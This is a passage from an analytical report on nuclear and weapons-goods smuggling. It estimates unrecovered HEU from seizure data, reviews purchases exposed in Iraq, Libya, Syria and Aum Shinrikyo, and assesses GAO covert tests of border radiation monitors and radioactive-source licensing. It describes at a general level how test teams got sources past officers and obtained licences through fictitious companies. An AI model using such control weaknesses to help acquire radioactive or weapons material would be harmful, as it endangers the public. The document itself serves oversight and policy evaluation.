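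The adjusted curve also changes the small packages, implying that about 37% of them weigh under 1 kg, compared with 67% of the seizures. Keeping the observed seizures unchanged and adding only a 9.5% share of heavy packages, averaging about 7 kg as on the new curve, gives an overall average of about 1.5 kg and a correction factor of 1.6. The best estimate would then be about 130 kg instead of 180 kg.

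Some correction of this kind is still reasonable, because a few heavy consignments could easily weigh more than all the other missing material, and authorities might never have found one.

### How the final range fits together

The table gives the central results before and after adding the disputed 18.5 kg from the Chelyabinsk plot.

| Method | Share recovered | Missing | Missing, with Chelyabinsk |
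|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from other trades | 18–24% | 60–90 kg | 120–160 kg |
| Yearly variation, without 1994 | 24% | 60 kg | 160 kg |
| Yearly variation, corrected | 15% | 110 kg | 220 kg |
| Capture-recapture | 20% | 80 kg | 160 kg |
| Best estimate | about 20% | 80 kg | 160 kg |
| Best estimate, allowing for larger packages | | 180 kg | 230 kg |

The apparent agreement among the four shares only weakly supports a figure of 20%. Two come from the faulty method based on yearly variation, and one is based on ivory, drugs, guns and paintings. Capture-recapture gives 20% only if there was exactly one recapture.

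The range of 90 to 250 kg is the spread of the earlier results, 40 to 110 kg, multiplied by 2.24, and is not a confidence interval. The 40 kg is the low end of the first method's estimate, but the spread leaves out that method's high end, 170 kg. Stanev and Fetter did include the high end in the calculation with Chelyabinsk. If they had also included it here, the main range would have been 90 to 380 kg.

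They describe 250 kg of HEU as enough for up to ten weapons, at 25 kg each. But the IAEA's 25 kg figure counts only the uranium-235 in the HEU. The seized HEU averaged just under half uranium-235, because some of the largest hauls were only 20% or 21% enriched. If the missing material is similar, 250 kg would be enough for about five weapons by the IAEA's measure.

Adding the Chelyabinsk case roughly doubles the estimate before the correction for larger packages. After the correction, adding the case raises the best estimate from 180 to 230 kg (range 100 to 430 kg). The correction raises the estimate less when the case is included because the average seizure is already heavier. The entry of 160 kg missing appears to be another error, since a recovery fraction of 24% would leave about 120 kg missing, and 160 kg is the total including what authorities seized.

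Foiling the Chelyabinsk plot adds 80 kg to the estimate of material missing elsewhere, even though the plotters reportedly never got the material out. This happens because the methods hold the recovery fraction nearly fixed. At 20%, each kilogram that authorities secure adds four to the estimate of what they missed. This makes sense for a steady trade with thousands of seizures, like cocaine, but with only 21 seizures, a single lucky arrest can greatly increase the estimate.

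### Whether the seizures are a random sample

All four methods treat seizures as random draws from everything that smugglers handle. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* raises the possibility of a "shadow market", organised by professionals, that the visible cases do not reflect. If amateurs offered 25 packages and police seized 21 of them, the record would look the same whether or not professionals had delivered another 50 unnoticed.

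This bias would make the estimates too low, but others would make them too high. Police posing as buyers created some of the demand behind the recorded cases, especially in Munich, and thefts committed to supply them are a poor guide to other thefts. The methods also count as still missing any uranium that thieves may have dumped when they found no buyer, or that Russia may have recovered without announcing it.

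Seizures of samples could also make the estimate too low or too high. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a Moldovan court found that the Chisinau group hoped to sell a kilogram of HEU for about $36 million. Police seized about four grams. If the kilogram existed, it was about 250 times heavier than the recorded seizure. If the sellers had only a few laboratory samples, scaling up from the four grams would add material to the estimate that never existed.

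Stanev and Fetter acknowledge most of these limitations, calling their assumptions highly questionable and the estimate a preliminary attempt. On the public evidence, some material has almost certainly escaped recovery, and tens of kilograms would be unsurprising. The calculations do not justify an upper limit of 250 kg. They also do not justify a lower limit of 90 kg, because the same methods give about 30 kg with three recaptures and no correction for larger packages.

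Stanev and Fetter point out that governments may hold information that would improve the estimate. Unpublished seizures would enlarge the sample. Forensic comparisons of every seized package would be even more useful, because each match changes the capture-recapture result so much. Stanev and Fetter also mention asking specialists in nuclear smuggling to estimate the seizure rate. The specialists could draw on secret knowledge without publishing it, but they would also lack evidence about successful smugglers. Even the National Intelligence Council, with access to secret reporting, did not know the total in 2011.

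### Material accounts as an upper limit

Plant inventory records could, in principle, be used to check these estimates without relying on seizures. A plant can add up the material it started with and everything it received, then subtract what it sent out and what it still has. The remainder is called the inventory difference, or "material unaccounted for" in older documents. If every plant did this precisely, the total would be an upper limit on how much thieves could have taken.

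The American accounts show how loose that limit is. Besides the 2,400 kg gap in plutonium, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the government's history of its uranium stocks, reports a gap of 3,200 kg of uranium-235 up to 1996, half of it at commercial sites. In *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), Sokolski puts the American total at nearly six tonnes, enough for at least 800 simple bombs, and says analysts assume the Russian gap is as large. Most of the seized HEU definitely or probably came from Russia, which publishes no plutonium balance. A limit of several tonnes is too high to help choose between 30 kg and 400 kg.

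Most of the American gap probably comes from overestimated production and from material that stuck to pipes and filters or went out with the waste, rather than from theft or misplacement. Plants in the early Cold War often calculated how much plutonium a reactor should have made instead of measuring it, and those calculations tended to be too high. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports that the plutonium gap shrank from 2,800 to 2,400 kg after 1994, as workers closing two sites found 400 kg. Of the 900 kg still unaccounted for at the Rocky Flats weapons plant, the department attributes 800 kg to waste the plant shipped to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s.

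Estimates of the plutonium in waste differ by more than the gap. The department put the amount at 9.7 tonnes in 2009, while the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary figure of 12.7 tonnes. If the higher figure is right and the categories match, the extra three tonnes would more than cover the gap, and the country would have more plutonium than it recorded making.

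An inventory difference is not an upper limit on the missing material, because measurement errors can offset a loss. The uranium accounts show an apparent gain of 422 kg of uranium-235 at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, nearly 17 significant quantities, so the measurements there must have been wrong by at least that much. A theft of 100 kg from such a site would have made the apparent gain smaller. Charles Ferguson's chapter in Sokolski's book quotes the physicist Thomas Cochran making the same point, that a difference of zero can result from a theft and a measurement error of equal size.

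The most serious allegation of nuclear theft in the United States concerns a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s. Sokolski writes that at least 100 kg of weapons-grade uranium went from there to Israel's weapons programme, while Ferguson treats the diversion as alleged. The plant's cumulative inventory difference was 345 kg of uranium-235, 269 kg of it from before 1968. That is large enough to include such a theft but does not confirm one. If it happened, this single diversion for a government took about five times as much as all the seizures that Stanev and Fetter counted, and it does not appear in any seizure record.

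## Weapons programmes whose purchases came to light later

Plant inventories are too imprecise to show how much illicit buyers have obtained, but a buyer's own stores and files can show it. Outsiders gained access to a few secret weapons programmes after a country lost a war, a senior official defected, or a government gave its programme up. Inspectors could then list what the programme had bought, including purchases missing from every seizure record. Where authorities had also stopped some shipments, the two figures give

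interception rate = intercepted ÷ (intercepted + delivered)

Both figures must cover the same goods and years. The delivered goods must have been illicit when the supplier sent them, because a lawful sale is not a failed interception. Few cases meet these conditions. In the others, the inspectors' list gives at best a minimum number of failed interceptions.

### Iraq before 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, while a special commission, UNSCOM, and later its successor, UNMOVIC, dealt with the rest. The press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA recalls that no hard information was available.

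Iraq's purchases came to light in stages. In September and October 1991, inspectors obtained a large cache of documents about the main nuclear project, according to an IAEA text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and a stock of carbon fibre. Iraq had hidden all this from inspectors for four years, although the inspectors had far more time and legal power than a customs officer has.

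The fullest history of the chemical, biological and missile purchases is UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). Inspectors pieced it together from suppliers' records, bank accounts, labels on crates, and interviews with everyone from senior managers to truck drivers. In one case, packaging they found led them to a company that had sold Iraq bacterial growth media, and its sales figures helped them press Iraq to admit parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

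More than 200 foreign suppliers contributed to the three programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. Iraq imported about 95% of its precursors, the chemicals from which it made its chemical weapons. It obtained over 1,000 tons of them through purchasing arrangements it developed as export controls tightened from 1984 onwards.

The 1,000 tons are better evidence of failed controls than the full list of purchases, because there were no international controls on dual-use chemical and biological goods before the mid-1980s. For example, after tests in the early 1980s, one foreign company supplied the chemical programme with assemblies for 50,000 artillery shells and 25,000 rockets, and those sales may not have broken any rule.

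UNMOVIC gives no figure for shipments that governments stopped before 1991, so its history cannot be used to calculate an interception rate. Seizures would also understate what the controls achieved, because customs has nothing to seize when a supplier turns down an order. Iraq acknowledged that the controls had caused shortages of precursors, slowed its missile projects and prevented it from buying fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant.

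The biological programme got around this failure by taking most of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had bought it for legitimate purposes. Border officers could not have intercepted those transfers, because the goods were already in the country.

The list of Iraq's purchases still had gaps after years of inspections. UNSCOM (1995) asked Iraq for new declarations because the latest revelations had made the old ones completely out of date. Iraq also denied at first that its intelligence service had helped to buy nuclear goods, and admitted this only when inspectors produced its own documents, according to an IAEA report circulated by the United Nations (1997). Some gaps remained because several other governments had not yet answered questions about what Iraq had bought (UNSCOM, 1999).

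Inspectors had two partial lists of suppliers, one from their own sources and one from Iraq. Iraq did not know exactly which suppliers the inspectors had found, and it often named ones they had not. In principle, capture-recapture methods could use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many suppliers were missing from both, but UNMOVIC does not report the overlap. Iraq also had the most reason to admit purchases that it thought inspectors already knew about, which would make the estimate too low.

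### Missile parts in the Tigris

For one later Iraqi case, there are figures for both the parts intercepted and the parts that got through. On 10 November 1995, acting on an intelligence tip, Jordan intercepted 240 Russian gyroscopes and accelerometers for missile guidance on their way to Iraq. In December, UNSCOM had Iraqi divers search the Tigris near Baghdad, and they found more than 200 other missile instruments and components, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros*. If these were all the parts sent, authorities intercepted at most 240 of 440, or 55%.

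The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, gives quite different numbers. Early reports put the seizure at 115 gyroscopes. Researchers at the PIR Center in Moscow later found that Iraq was due to receive over 800 and had already received a sample of ten. On these figures, authorities intercepted 115 of 125, or 92%. The remaining 675 or more count in the ratio only if someone tried to ship them. The accounts may differ partly because one counts only gyroscopes and the other counts several kinds of components.

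Counting shipments gives a third estimate. UNMOVIC describes one intercepted shipment and at least two earlier deliveries in what appears to be the same case, so the interception rate would be one in three or lower.

Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines between 1999 and 2002, while it was under UN sanctions and no inspectors were in the country. Inspectors learned the scale of these purchases after they returned in November 2002.

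### Libya and the Khan network

A. Q. Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later sold the technology abroad through a network of middlemen and manufacturers. His first major deal was with Iran in 1987, according to openDemocracy, and deals with North Korea and Libya followed. Libya's purchases are the best documented, because in December 2003 its government renounced nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect what it had bought.

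The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists deliveries to Libya from 1997 to 2002. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and components for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of a more advanced type and a small amount of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. A much larger cylinder of the compound arrived in February 2001, bringing the total to about two tonnes. Libya received a machine workshop late that year and documents on weapon design by early 2002. It had also ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and parts for them began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

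On 4 October 2003, Italian authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and seized five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) lists nine kinds of part, about 25,400 pieces in all, from a factory in Malaysia. But a sixth container of parts from the same ship escaped notice and reached Libya in March 2004, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records in a footnote.

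The interception rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt:

- Authorities stopped five of the six known containers of centrifuge parts on the ship, or 83%.
- The factory sent out its products in four consignments. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* identifies the seized shipment as the fourth. If the other three reached Libya, as seems likely, authorities stopped one in four, or 25%.
- The IAEA's account contains six deliveries or series of deliveries between 1997 and the seizure. Adding the BBC China shipment makes seven, of which authorities stopped one, or 14%.

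These figures are all rough. With only four consignments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81% on the basis of chance alone. The 14% was calculated by counting a long series of shipments as one delivery, so it is too high if most of the series got through. It could also be too low, because British customs and other governments had stopped other goods bound for Libya's weapons programmes, though their number is not public.

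The Malaysian police also relayed two claims by B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman who worked closely with Khan. Tahir said that another consignment for Libya's nuclear programme was on the BBC China but was not seized, and that a further shipment arrived after the seizure. If true, these claims would lower the 14% further. But Tahir was a suspect, and the police defended a Malaysian company embarrassed by the seizure in their release, so the claims need independent support.

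Some goods never arrived even though nobody intercepted them. The network had discussed supplying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, ten times what it delivered. Some centrifuge parts were also missing. According to the Arms Control Association, a US official suggested that suppliers might have cheated Libya or taken the parts back, or that a third party might have them. These failures should count as interceptions only if an authority caused them.

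Sanctions did stop one earlier deal. Libya agreed to buy centrifuge technology from Khan in 1991, but the UN embargo of 1992 left much of the equipment in storage abroad. Iranian scientists later received some of it.

Equipment found in South Africa is harder to classify. The seizure on the BBC China led to a raid in Johannesburg, where officials found a large system built to operate 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The IAEA had reported in 2004 that supporting equipment in an African country had stayed there because Libya had changed its policy. If this was the same equipment, the raid recovered goods from a sale that had already collapsed.

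Libya received most of what the network is known to have shipped, yet it never enriched any uranium. It had no complete set of advanced centrifuges, because none of their rotating parts had arrived. An acquirer can therefore fail even when few shipments are intercepted, especially when it needs a very large number of parts and the skill to assemble them. RUSI estimates that Libya's order required about a million parts, so those seized on the BBC China were roughly 2.5% of the total.

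### Syria's declared chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and declared its stockpile to the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. AFP reported that by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 1,300 tonnes declared. The stockpile included mustard agent, sarin, VX and precursors, according to NTI's *Syria Chemical Overview*, but the declaration is confidential.

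Governments had long known that Syria was buying abroad. In 2008 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told senators that Syria was still seeking precursors and expertise from foreign sources, according to a chronology by NTI (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Syria's Chemical Weapons* also describes continuing attempts to buy precursors. Neither account gives the number of attempts that governments stopped.

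Mediapart reports that West German intelligence showed little interest in chemical exports to Syria that continued for almost two decades. Syrian scientists told Mediapart that the German company Merck could not have known the final purpose of the chemicals it supplied, because they were several steps away from sarin and included harmless products. If no licence was needed and the supplier was not deceived, such sales are not failed interceptions, even if the chemicals later went into weapons.

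The 1,300 tonnes cannot be converted into a number of missed shipments. The figure includes agents that Syria made itself as well as precursors, and it excludes whatever the programme had used or thrown away before the declaration. The declaration is also incomplete. By March 2021 the OPCW still had 19 unresolved issues with it, including unknown and potentially significant quantities of chemical agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete*. Illicit trade also continued after 2013, as the unlicensed Belgian exports show.

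Syria's stockpile therefore shows only that export controls did not stop the country from building a large chemical arsenal. Estimating even a minimum number of illicit shipments would require the purchase records behind the declaration.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the only non-state buyer among these cases. It released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 12. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) began their study, *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly because the group's weapons development was much less well known than the subway attack.

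Aum bought good equipment for its chemical plant on the open market and also obtained the raw materials for sarin. Within a month of the Matsumoto attack, police traced purchases of these materials to a front company owned by the group, according to FCCJ, Japan's foreign correspondents' club. By then it was too late to intercept them, and police did not raid the plant until after the subway attack, eight months later.

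Two of the group's members had already pleaded guilty in Australia in 1993 to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. This may count as an interception, depending on what the chemicals were for, but it did not end the weapons programme. There is no public total of the group's purchases from which to calculate an interception rate.

One purchase failed for commercial reasons. In March 1995 Aum tried to buy an industrial laser from an American company and wanted it immediately. The company said it would need weeks to build the machine to order, and Aum broke off the talks. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons* dates this to two days before the subway attack. Anyone who counted undelivered goods as interceptions would wrongly attribute this failure to export controls.

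### Comparing deliveries with interceptions

"No figure" in the table means that the accounts give no total number of interceptions. "None reported" means that they describe the purchases in some detail without mentioning an interception.

| Item | Delivered | Intercepted | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: precursors bought as controls tightened | Over 1,000 tons | No figure | UN inspections after the 1991 war |
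| Iraq: missile-guidance parts, 1995 | Over 200 | 240 | Tip to Jordan, then a search of the Tigris |
| Iraq: missile engines, 1999–2002 | At least 380 | No figure | UN inspections from November 2002 |
| Libya: complete centrifuges, 1997–2000 | 22 | None reported | Libya's disarmament |
| Libya: uranium hexafluoride, 2000–01 | About 2 tonnes | None reported | Libya's disarmament |
| Libya: centrifuge parts on the BBC China | 1 container | 5 containers | Italian search, then Libya's notice to the IAEA |
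| Libya: consignments from the Malaysian factory | Probably 3 | 1 | Factory records and Libya's disarmament |
| Syria: agents and precursors | 1,300 tonnes declared, imported share unknown | No figure | Syria's 2013 declaration |
| Aum Shinrikyo: raw materials for sarin | Number of purchases unknown | None reported | Police inquiry after the 1994 attack |

Three rows allow a meaningful ratio: the guidance parts (at most 55%), the containers (83%) and the factory consignments (25%). The last two describe the same seizure. All three are known in detail partly because intelligence led to an interception, so they probably overstate how often authorities stopped such shipments. The rate for rows marked "none reported" would be zero if the record is complete, but governments may have kept some interceptions secret.

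### Whether other programmes would look the same

Exposed programmes are a biased sample of all attempts to buy weapons goods. Suppose 20 governments try, and controls stop 15 of them before they build anything worth inspecting. The other five succeed, and inspectors later examine three of them. Controls failed in all three cases, although they stopped 75% of the buyers. The sample can also make controls look more effective than they are, because the most careful buyers may never be exposed. If ten more governments had succeeded without anyone finding out, controls would have stopped only 15 of 30, or 50%.

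Libya's case raises a further problem, because the seizure may have helped expose the programme. The Los Angeles Times and the Bush administration both credited the seizure with spurring Libya to disarm. Libya had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s, so the seizure was probably not the only cause. But if seizures make disarmament more likely, exposed programmes will have had more seizures than hidden ones.

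States also have advantages that small groups lack. Iraq had oil money, used about 80 foreign bank branches, and had civilian industries that needed many of the same goods as its weapons programmes. It could reorder if it lost a shipment, whereas a small group might be unable to replace one. But a small group may need far fewer deliveries, which gives authorities fewer chances to notice. Aum's purchases show that a private organisation could buy what it needed for a chemical attack, though Aum was unusually well funded and organised.

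By 2000 British intelligence had evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. Britain then delayed action against the network to learn more about its other customers. The deliveries to Libya from 2000 to 2003 still count as failures to intercept, but authorities may have deliberately let some of them through. They are therefore poor evidence of how many shipments authorities would miss if they tried to stop every one they knew about.

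The seized parts were hard to recognise. When Malaysian police showed photographs of them to the country's nuclear experts, the experts could not say with confidence that the parts were for centrifuges, because other industries could use similar ones. Customs inspectors who did not know about the network would probably have let the containers through in a routine inspection.

Controls have tightened since most of these purchases. In April 2004, a few months after Libya's disclosure, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to control exports of weapons-related goods and to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction. A buyer who faced no licensing rules in 1980 would face them in most countries today. Tighter controls should have some effect, since much weaker ones caused Iraq real shortages in the 1980s.

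Iraq adapted to export controls by moving much of its buying to countries with weaker rules in the 1980s. It also obtained missile engines while under UN sanctions, which were stricter than ordinary export controls. UNMOVIC concluded that export licences based on a buyer's written assurances were not enough without checks on where the goods ended up. RUSI argues that the risk from networks like Khan's persists. The IAEA warned in 2008 that much of the Khan network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which makes it easier to copy and pass on.

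These arguments make it plausible that later networks could get past later controls, but they do not show how often. None of the four cases includes a reasonably complete list of purchases made after 2004, so the cases cannot show whether authorities have stopped a larger share of purchases since then.

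## Covert tests of border detectors and radioactive source licensing

Smugglers and secret weapons programmes do not disclose how many shipments they attempt. In a covert test, investigators with official permission try to get past a control themselves, so they know exactly how many attempts they made and do not have to estimate how many went undetected. The same was true of the researchers who placed test orders for synthetic DNA.

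Covert tests measure the interception rate only for the testers' attempts. That rate is a better guide to the rate for real smugglers when there are more tests and they more closely resemble a real plot. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published the results of several tests, none with more than three attempts. The border agency has run a much larger series, but its results are secret.

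### Two border crossings in 2005

On 14 December 2005, two teams of GAO investigators drove into the United States with radioactive sources, one from Canada and one from Mexico. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2006), radiation monitors detected the material at both crossings. Officers took both cars aside and confirmed that the contents were radioactive, but let both teams in because they wrongly accepted that the sources were authorised.

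The detectors alarmed in both tests, but officers let the radioactive material through each time. The detection rate was therefore 100% and the interception rate was zero, although a count of alarms would have recorded both tests as successes.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agreed to develop a way of checking authorisations with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) cites reviews in 2008 and 2018 that found CBP had not properly carried this out. CBP then revised its procedures again. GAO tried to test the new procedures but gave up because it could not arrange an import that was both safe and a genuine test of customs.

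The NRC disputed GAO's claim that each team carried enough material for a dirty bomb, saying its own threshold was much higher. This objection affects how serious the failure was, but not whether officers should have let the cars through.

### Licences and purchases, 2007 to 2022

GAO's next three investigations tested the licensing system that controls who may buy radioactive sources. The NRC issues licences in some states, but most states issue their own under agreements with the NRC. All three used fictitious companies and focused on Category 3 sources, the least hazardous of the three categories the IAEA considers dangerous.

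*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes two applications GAO made for radioactive source licences. The NRC granted one licence in about four weeks. GAO withdrew the other application after a state examiner said she would visit the company's office, which did not exist. Two suppliers then agreed to sell GAO machines that together contained a Category 3 quantity of material, but GAO did not buy them.

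The state never refused the application that GAO withdrew, but a visit would almost certainly have exposed the company, so it is reasonable to count the application as stopped.

GAO applied for three more licences in 2015. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that regulators refused two after visiting the premises and granted the third. GAO used that licence to get commitments from sellers to supply a more dangerous Category 2 quantity, but again bought nothing. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* notes that all three regulators used essentially the same guidance. The state that issued the licence later found that its reviewer had not followed all the procedures. A control's interception rate can therefore depend on who applies it.

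In 2022, GAO reported that it had paid two American vendors for Category 3 radioactive sources. It refused both shipments on arrival, so the material never left the control of the vendors and shippers.

Those two purchases were GAO's main finding, but an appendix describes another order, which failed. A foreign vendor checked the buyer's licence with a state regulator, although no US rule required it to and it stood to lose a sale. The regulator recognised the licence as fraudulent and alerted the FBI. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts this as a third order, which makes the result two successes in three attempts, not two in two. Even in a covert test, the total number of attempts is known only if investigators report every one.

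### What two or three attempts can establish

Testers succeeded in both border crossings, which puts their true success rate above 22% with 95% confidence. The interception rate was therefore probably below 78%. Two tests can't support a tighter limit, because testers with only a 22% chance of getting through would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

The table gives the interception rate in each test and the range of true rates compatible with it at 95% confidence. The ranges allow for error in both directions, so the upper limit for the border crossings is 84% instead of the 78% that a one-sided limit would give.

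| Test | Attempts | Stopped | Interception rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border crossings, 2005 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0–84% |
| Licence applications, 2007 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1–99% |
| Licence applications, 2015 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 9–99% |
| Orders for sources, reported in 2022 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1–91% |

In 2015, GAO tried three times to obtain a licence and succeeded once, so the measured interception rate was 67%. That result is compatible with a true interception rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. If one official had decided differently, the measured rate would have been 33% or 100%.

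The rise in the share of applications stopped, from 50% in 2007 to 67% in 2015, is therefore not evidence that licensing improved. Pooling the two tests gives three applications stopped out of five, or 60%, with a range of 15% to 95%. The pooled figure also combines two different systems, because the NRC tightened its screening of applicants between the tests.

Showing that a control works well takes many more tests. Officers would have to stop 29 attempts in a row to establish with 95% confidence that the interception rate was above 90%, and 299 in a row for a rate above 99%.

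A few tests can still reveal faults. A single licence issued to a company that doesn't exist proves that the failure is possible, and an inquiry can then find the cause. The NRC did not need to know the failure rate before it changed its screening in 2007.

### The 144 customs tests

CBP has run enough covert tests to provide more information about interception rates. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) reports 144 covert tests with radioactive material in fiscal years 2006 to 2013, at 86 of the 655 locations CBP considered for testing. CBP recorded a success only if an officer or agent both detected the source and stopped it, so an alarm followed by a release, as in 2005, would count as a failure.

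The table's last column shows roughly how precise each estimate would be if CBP had chosen the sites at random and the true rate were 50%, the value at which the margin of error is widest.

| Type of site | Sites | Tests | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airports | 324 | 20 | ±22 |
| Land crossings | 112 | 31 | ±18 |
| Seaports | 184 | 48 | ±14 |
| Permanent road checkpoints | 35 | 45 | ±15 |
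| All sites | 655 | 144 | ±8 |

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, classed the success rates as sensitive, so GAO removed them from the public version of its report and said only that they differed between types of site. According to GAO, CBP attributed failures in both 2009–11 and 2012–13 to officers not following procedures, equipment not always working as designed, and officers making mistakes, mainly for lack of training. Weaknesses at road checkpoints also persisted for five years. Failures were therefore not confined to one day or one site, but these findings do not show how common they were.

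Even the secret results could not provide a national interception rate, because CBP did not choose the sites at random. It considered each site's traffic and size, managers' requests, and earlier test results. Nearly a third of the tests took place at road checkpoints, which make up only 5% of the sites.

Such a mismatch can have a large effect. If officers stopped 90% of tests at checkpoints and 50% everywhere else, the average over the 144 tests would be 62.5%, but the average over all 655 sites would be 52%. CBP could use the secret figures to correct for the mix of site types, but not for differences between tested and untested sites of the same type.

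GAO calculated that 85 tests a year at random sites would be enough to estimate the national rate to within 10 percentage points. CBP averaged 18 a year and never ran more than 42 in any year. Officials said they could not afford a representative sample, since they had $1 million for covert tests of all kinds from 2009 to 2013.

After GAO's review, CBP began choosing test sites by risk, and by November 2016 it was using a list of high-risk countries, cargoes and ports to set priorities, according to GAO. This should help CBP find the most dangerous weaknesses sooner, but it makes a simple average of the results even less representative of the border as a whole. To get representative results as well, CBP could set aside some tests each year for sites picked at random.

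The tests provide the least data on weapon-usable material. CBP ran only one or two tests a year with substitutes that give off similar radiation, for a total of at most 16 over the eight years. Even if officers had stopped all 16, that would show only that the true interception rate was probably above 83%.

### The regulator's response and the abandoned rule

The NRC has usually accepted that GAO found a fault but disputed how dangerous it was. In 2007 it temporarily stopped issuing new licences of the kind GAO had obtained, then required new applicants to meet its staff in person. The NRC (2007) still called the risk small, saying a dirty bomb made from the machines would give a radiation dose comparable to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach.

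After the 2015 applications, the NRC retrained licensing staff but judged its rules adequate. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require regulators to visit every unknown applicant before issuing a licence. GAO considers this enough to satisfy its 2016 recommendation on security reviews.

The 2022 purchases led to a longer dispute. GAO wanted the NRC to immediately order sellers to verify Category 3 licences with a regulator. The NRC agreed with the requirement but preferred to add it through the normal rule-making process. It argued that GAO had looked only at the possible consequences of a dirty bomb and ignored how likely an attack was.

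GAO replied that the NRC had left out most of the consequences. In deciding what security to require, the NRC counted prompt deaths and immediate health effects but not economic damage. GAO pointed to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that released less than a Category 3 quantity and cost $156 million in clean-up and other expenses. The accident is good evidence that economic damage can be large. However, the NRC is right that a successful test purchase does not show how many people are trying to buy radioactive material for an attack.

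The NRC also defended its controls on the more dangerous Category 1 and 2 sources. Sellers must verify licences for these sources before each transfer, and there are about 11,000 such transfers a year. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that GAO left these sources out because it agreed that the controls were effective. GAO said only that it did not try to buy them because the stricter check applied. The 2022 investigation therefore did not test this check, though it may well be effective.

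The proposed rule would have extended the same kind of check to Category 3. NRC staff sent a draft to the agency's commissioners in December 2022. In the meantime, the NRC (2023) reminded sellers that they could already contact a regulator voluntarily, as the foreign vendor had done.

NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that the four commissioners deadlocked on the draft rule, with two approving it and two approving some parts and rejecting others. Wright, in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, supported updating outdated verification methods but opposed stricter requirements for Category 3 transfers. NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) records that the commission declared itself "unable to reach a decision" and formally dropped the rule on 2 April 2024.

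According to GAO, the NRC had taken no further action on the requirement by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed its work on making licences harder to forge. It had planned to finish testing by the end of fiscal year 2025 and now expects to complete the work in early 2027.

The NRC is rewriting its regulations more broadly. In April, its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed new security rules for the more dangerous sources. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version. In May, the NRC (2026) proposed changes to the licensing of radioactive material in general, to make the process less burdensome. They include a new class of general licences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026). Neither proposal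 looks like an obvious way to revive the abandoned check, since the first concerns Categories 1 and 2 and the second is meant to lighten requirements.

### How far the results apply to real plots

Even a large random sample of sites would probably overstate the interception rate for a well-informed smuggler, who could avoid the better-run crossings. The bias from CBP's choice of sites is harder to judge. Testing busy sites could overstate the rate across all sites, because busy sites may have better equipment and more practised staff. Returning to sites that had failed before would understate it, unless those sites had since improved.

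The testers' skill probably makes controls look weaker than they would be against most criminals. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reports an independent panel's finding that GAO's team knew in 2007 every step the NRC would take with its application. The team learned this from public guidance, so a careful criminal could have known it too. But GAO also had trained investigators, expert advice and plenty of time, so its results are a better guide to how a well-organised group would fare than to how an amateur would.

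GAO's investigators also had no reason to fear prison. A real smuggler may be visibly afraid, like the driver at Rousse in 1999, so the tests again understate the interception rate for real smugglers. Fear of prison also deters some people from trying at all. Covert tests can't measure this benefit of enforcement because the testers always make the attempt.

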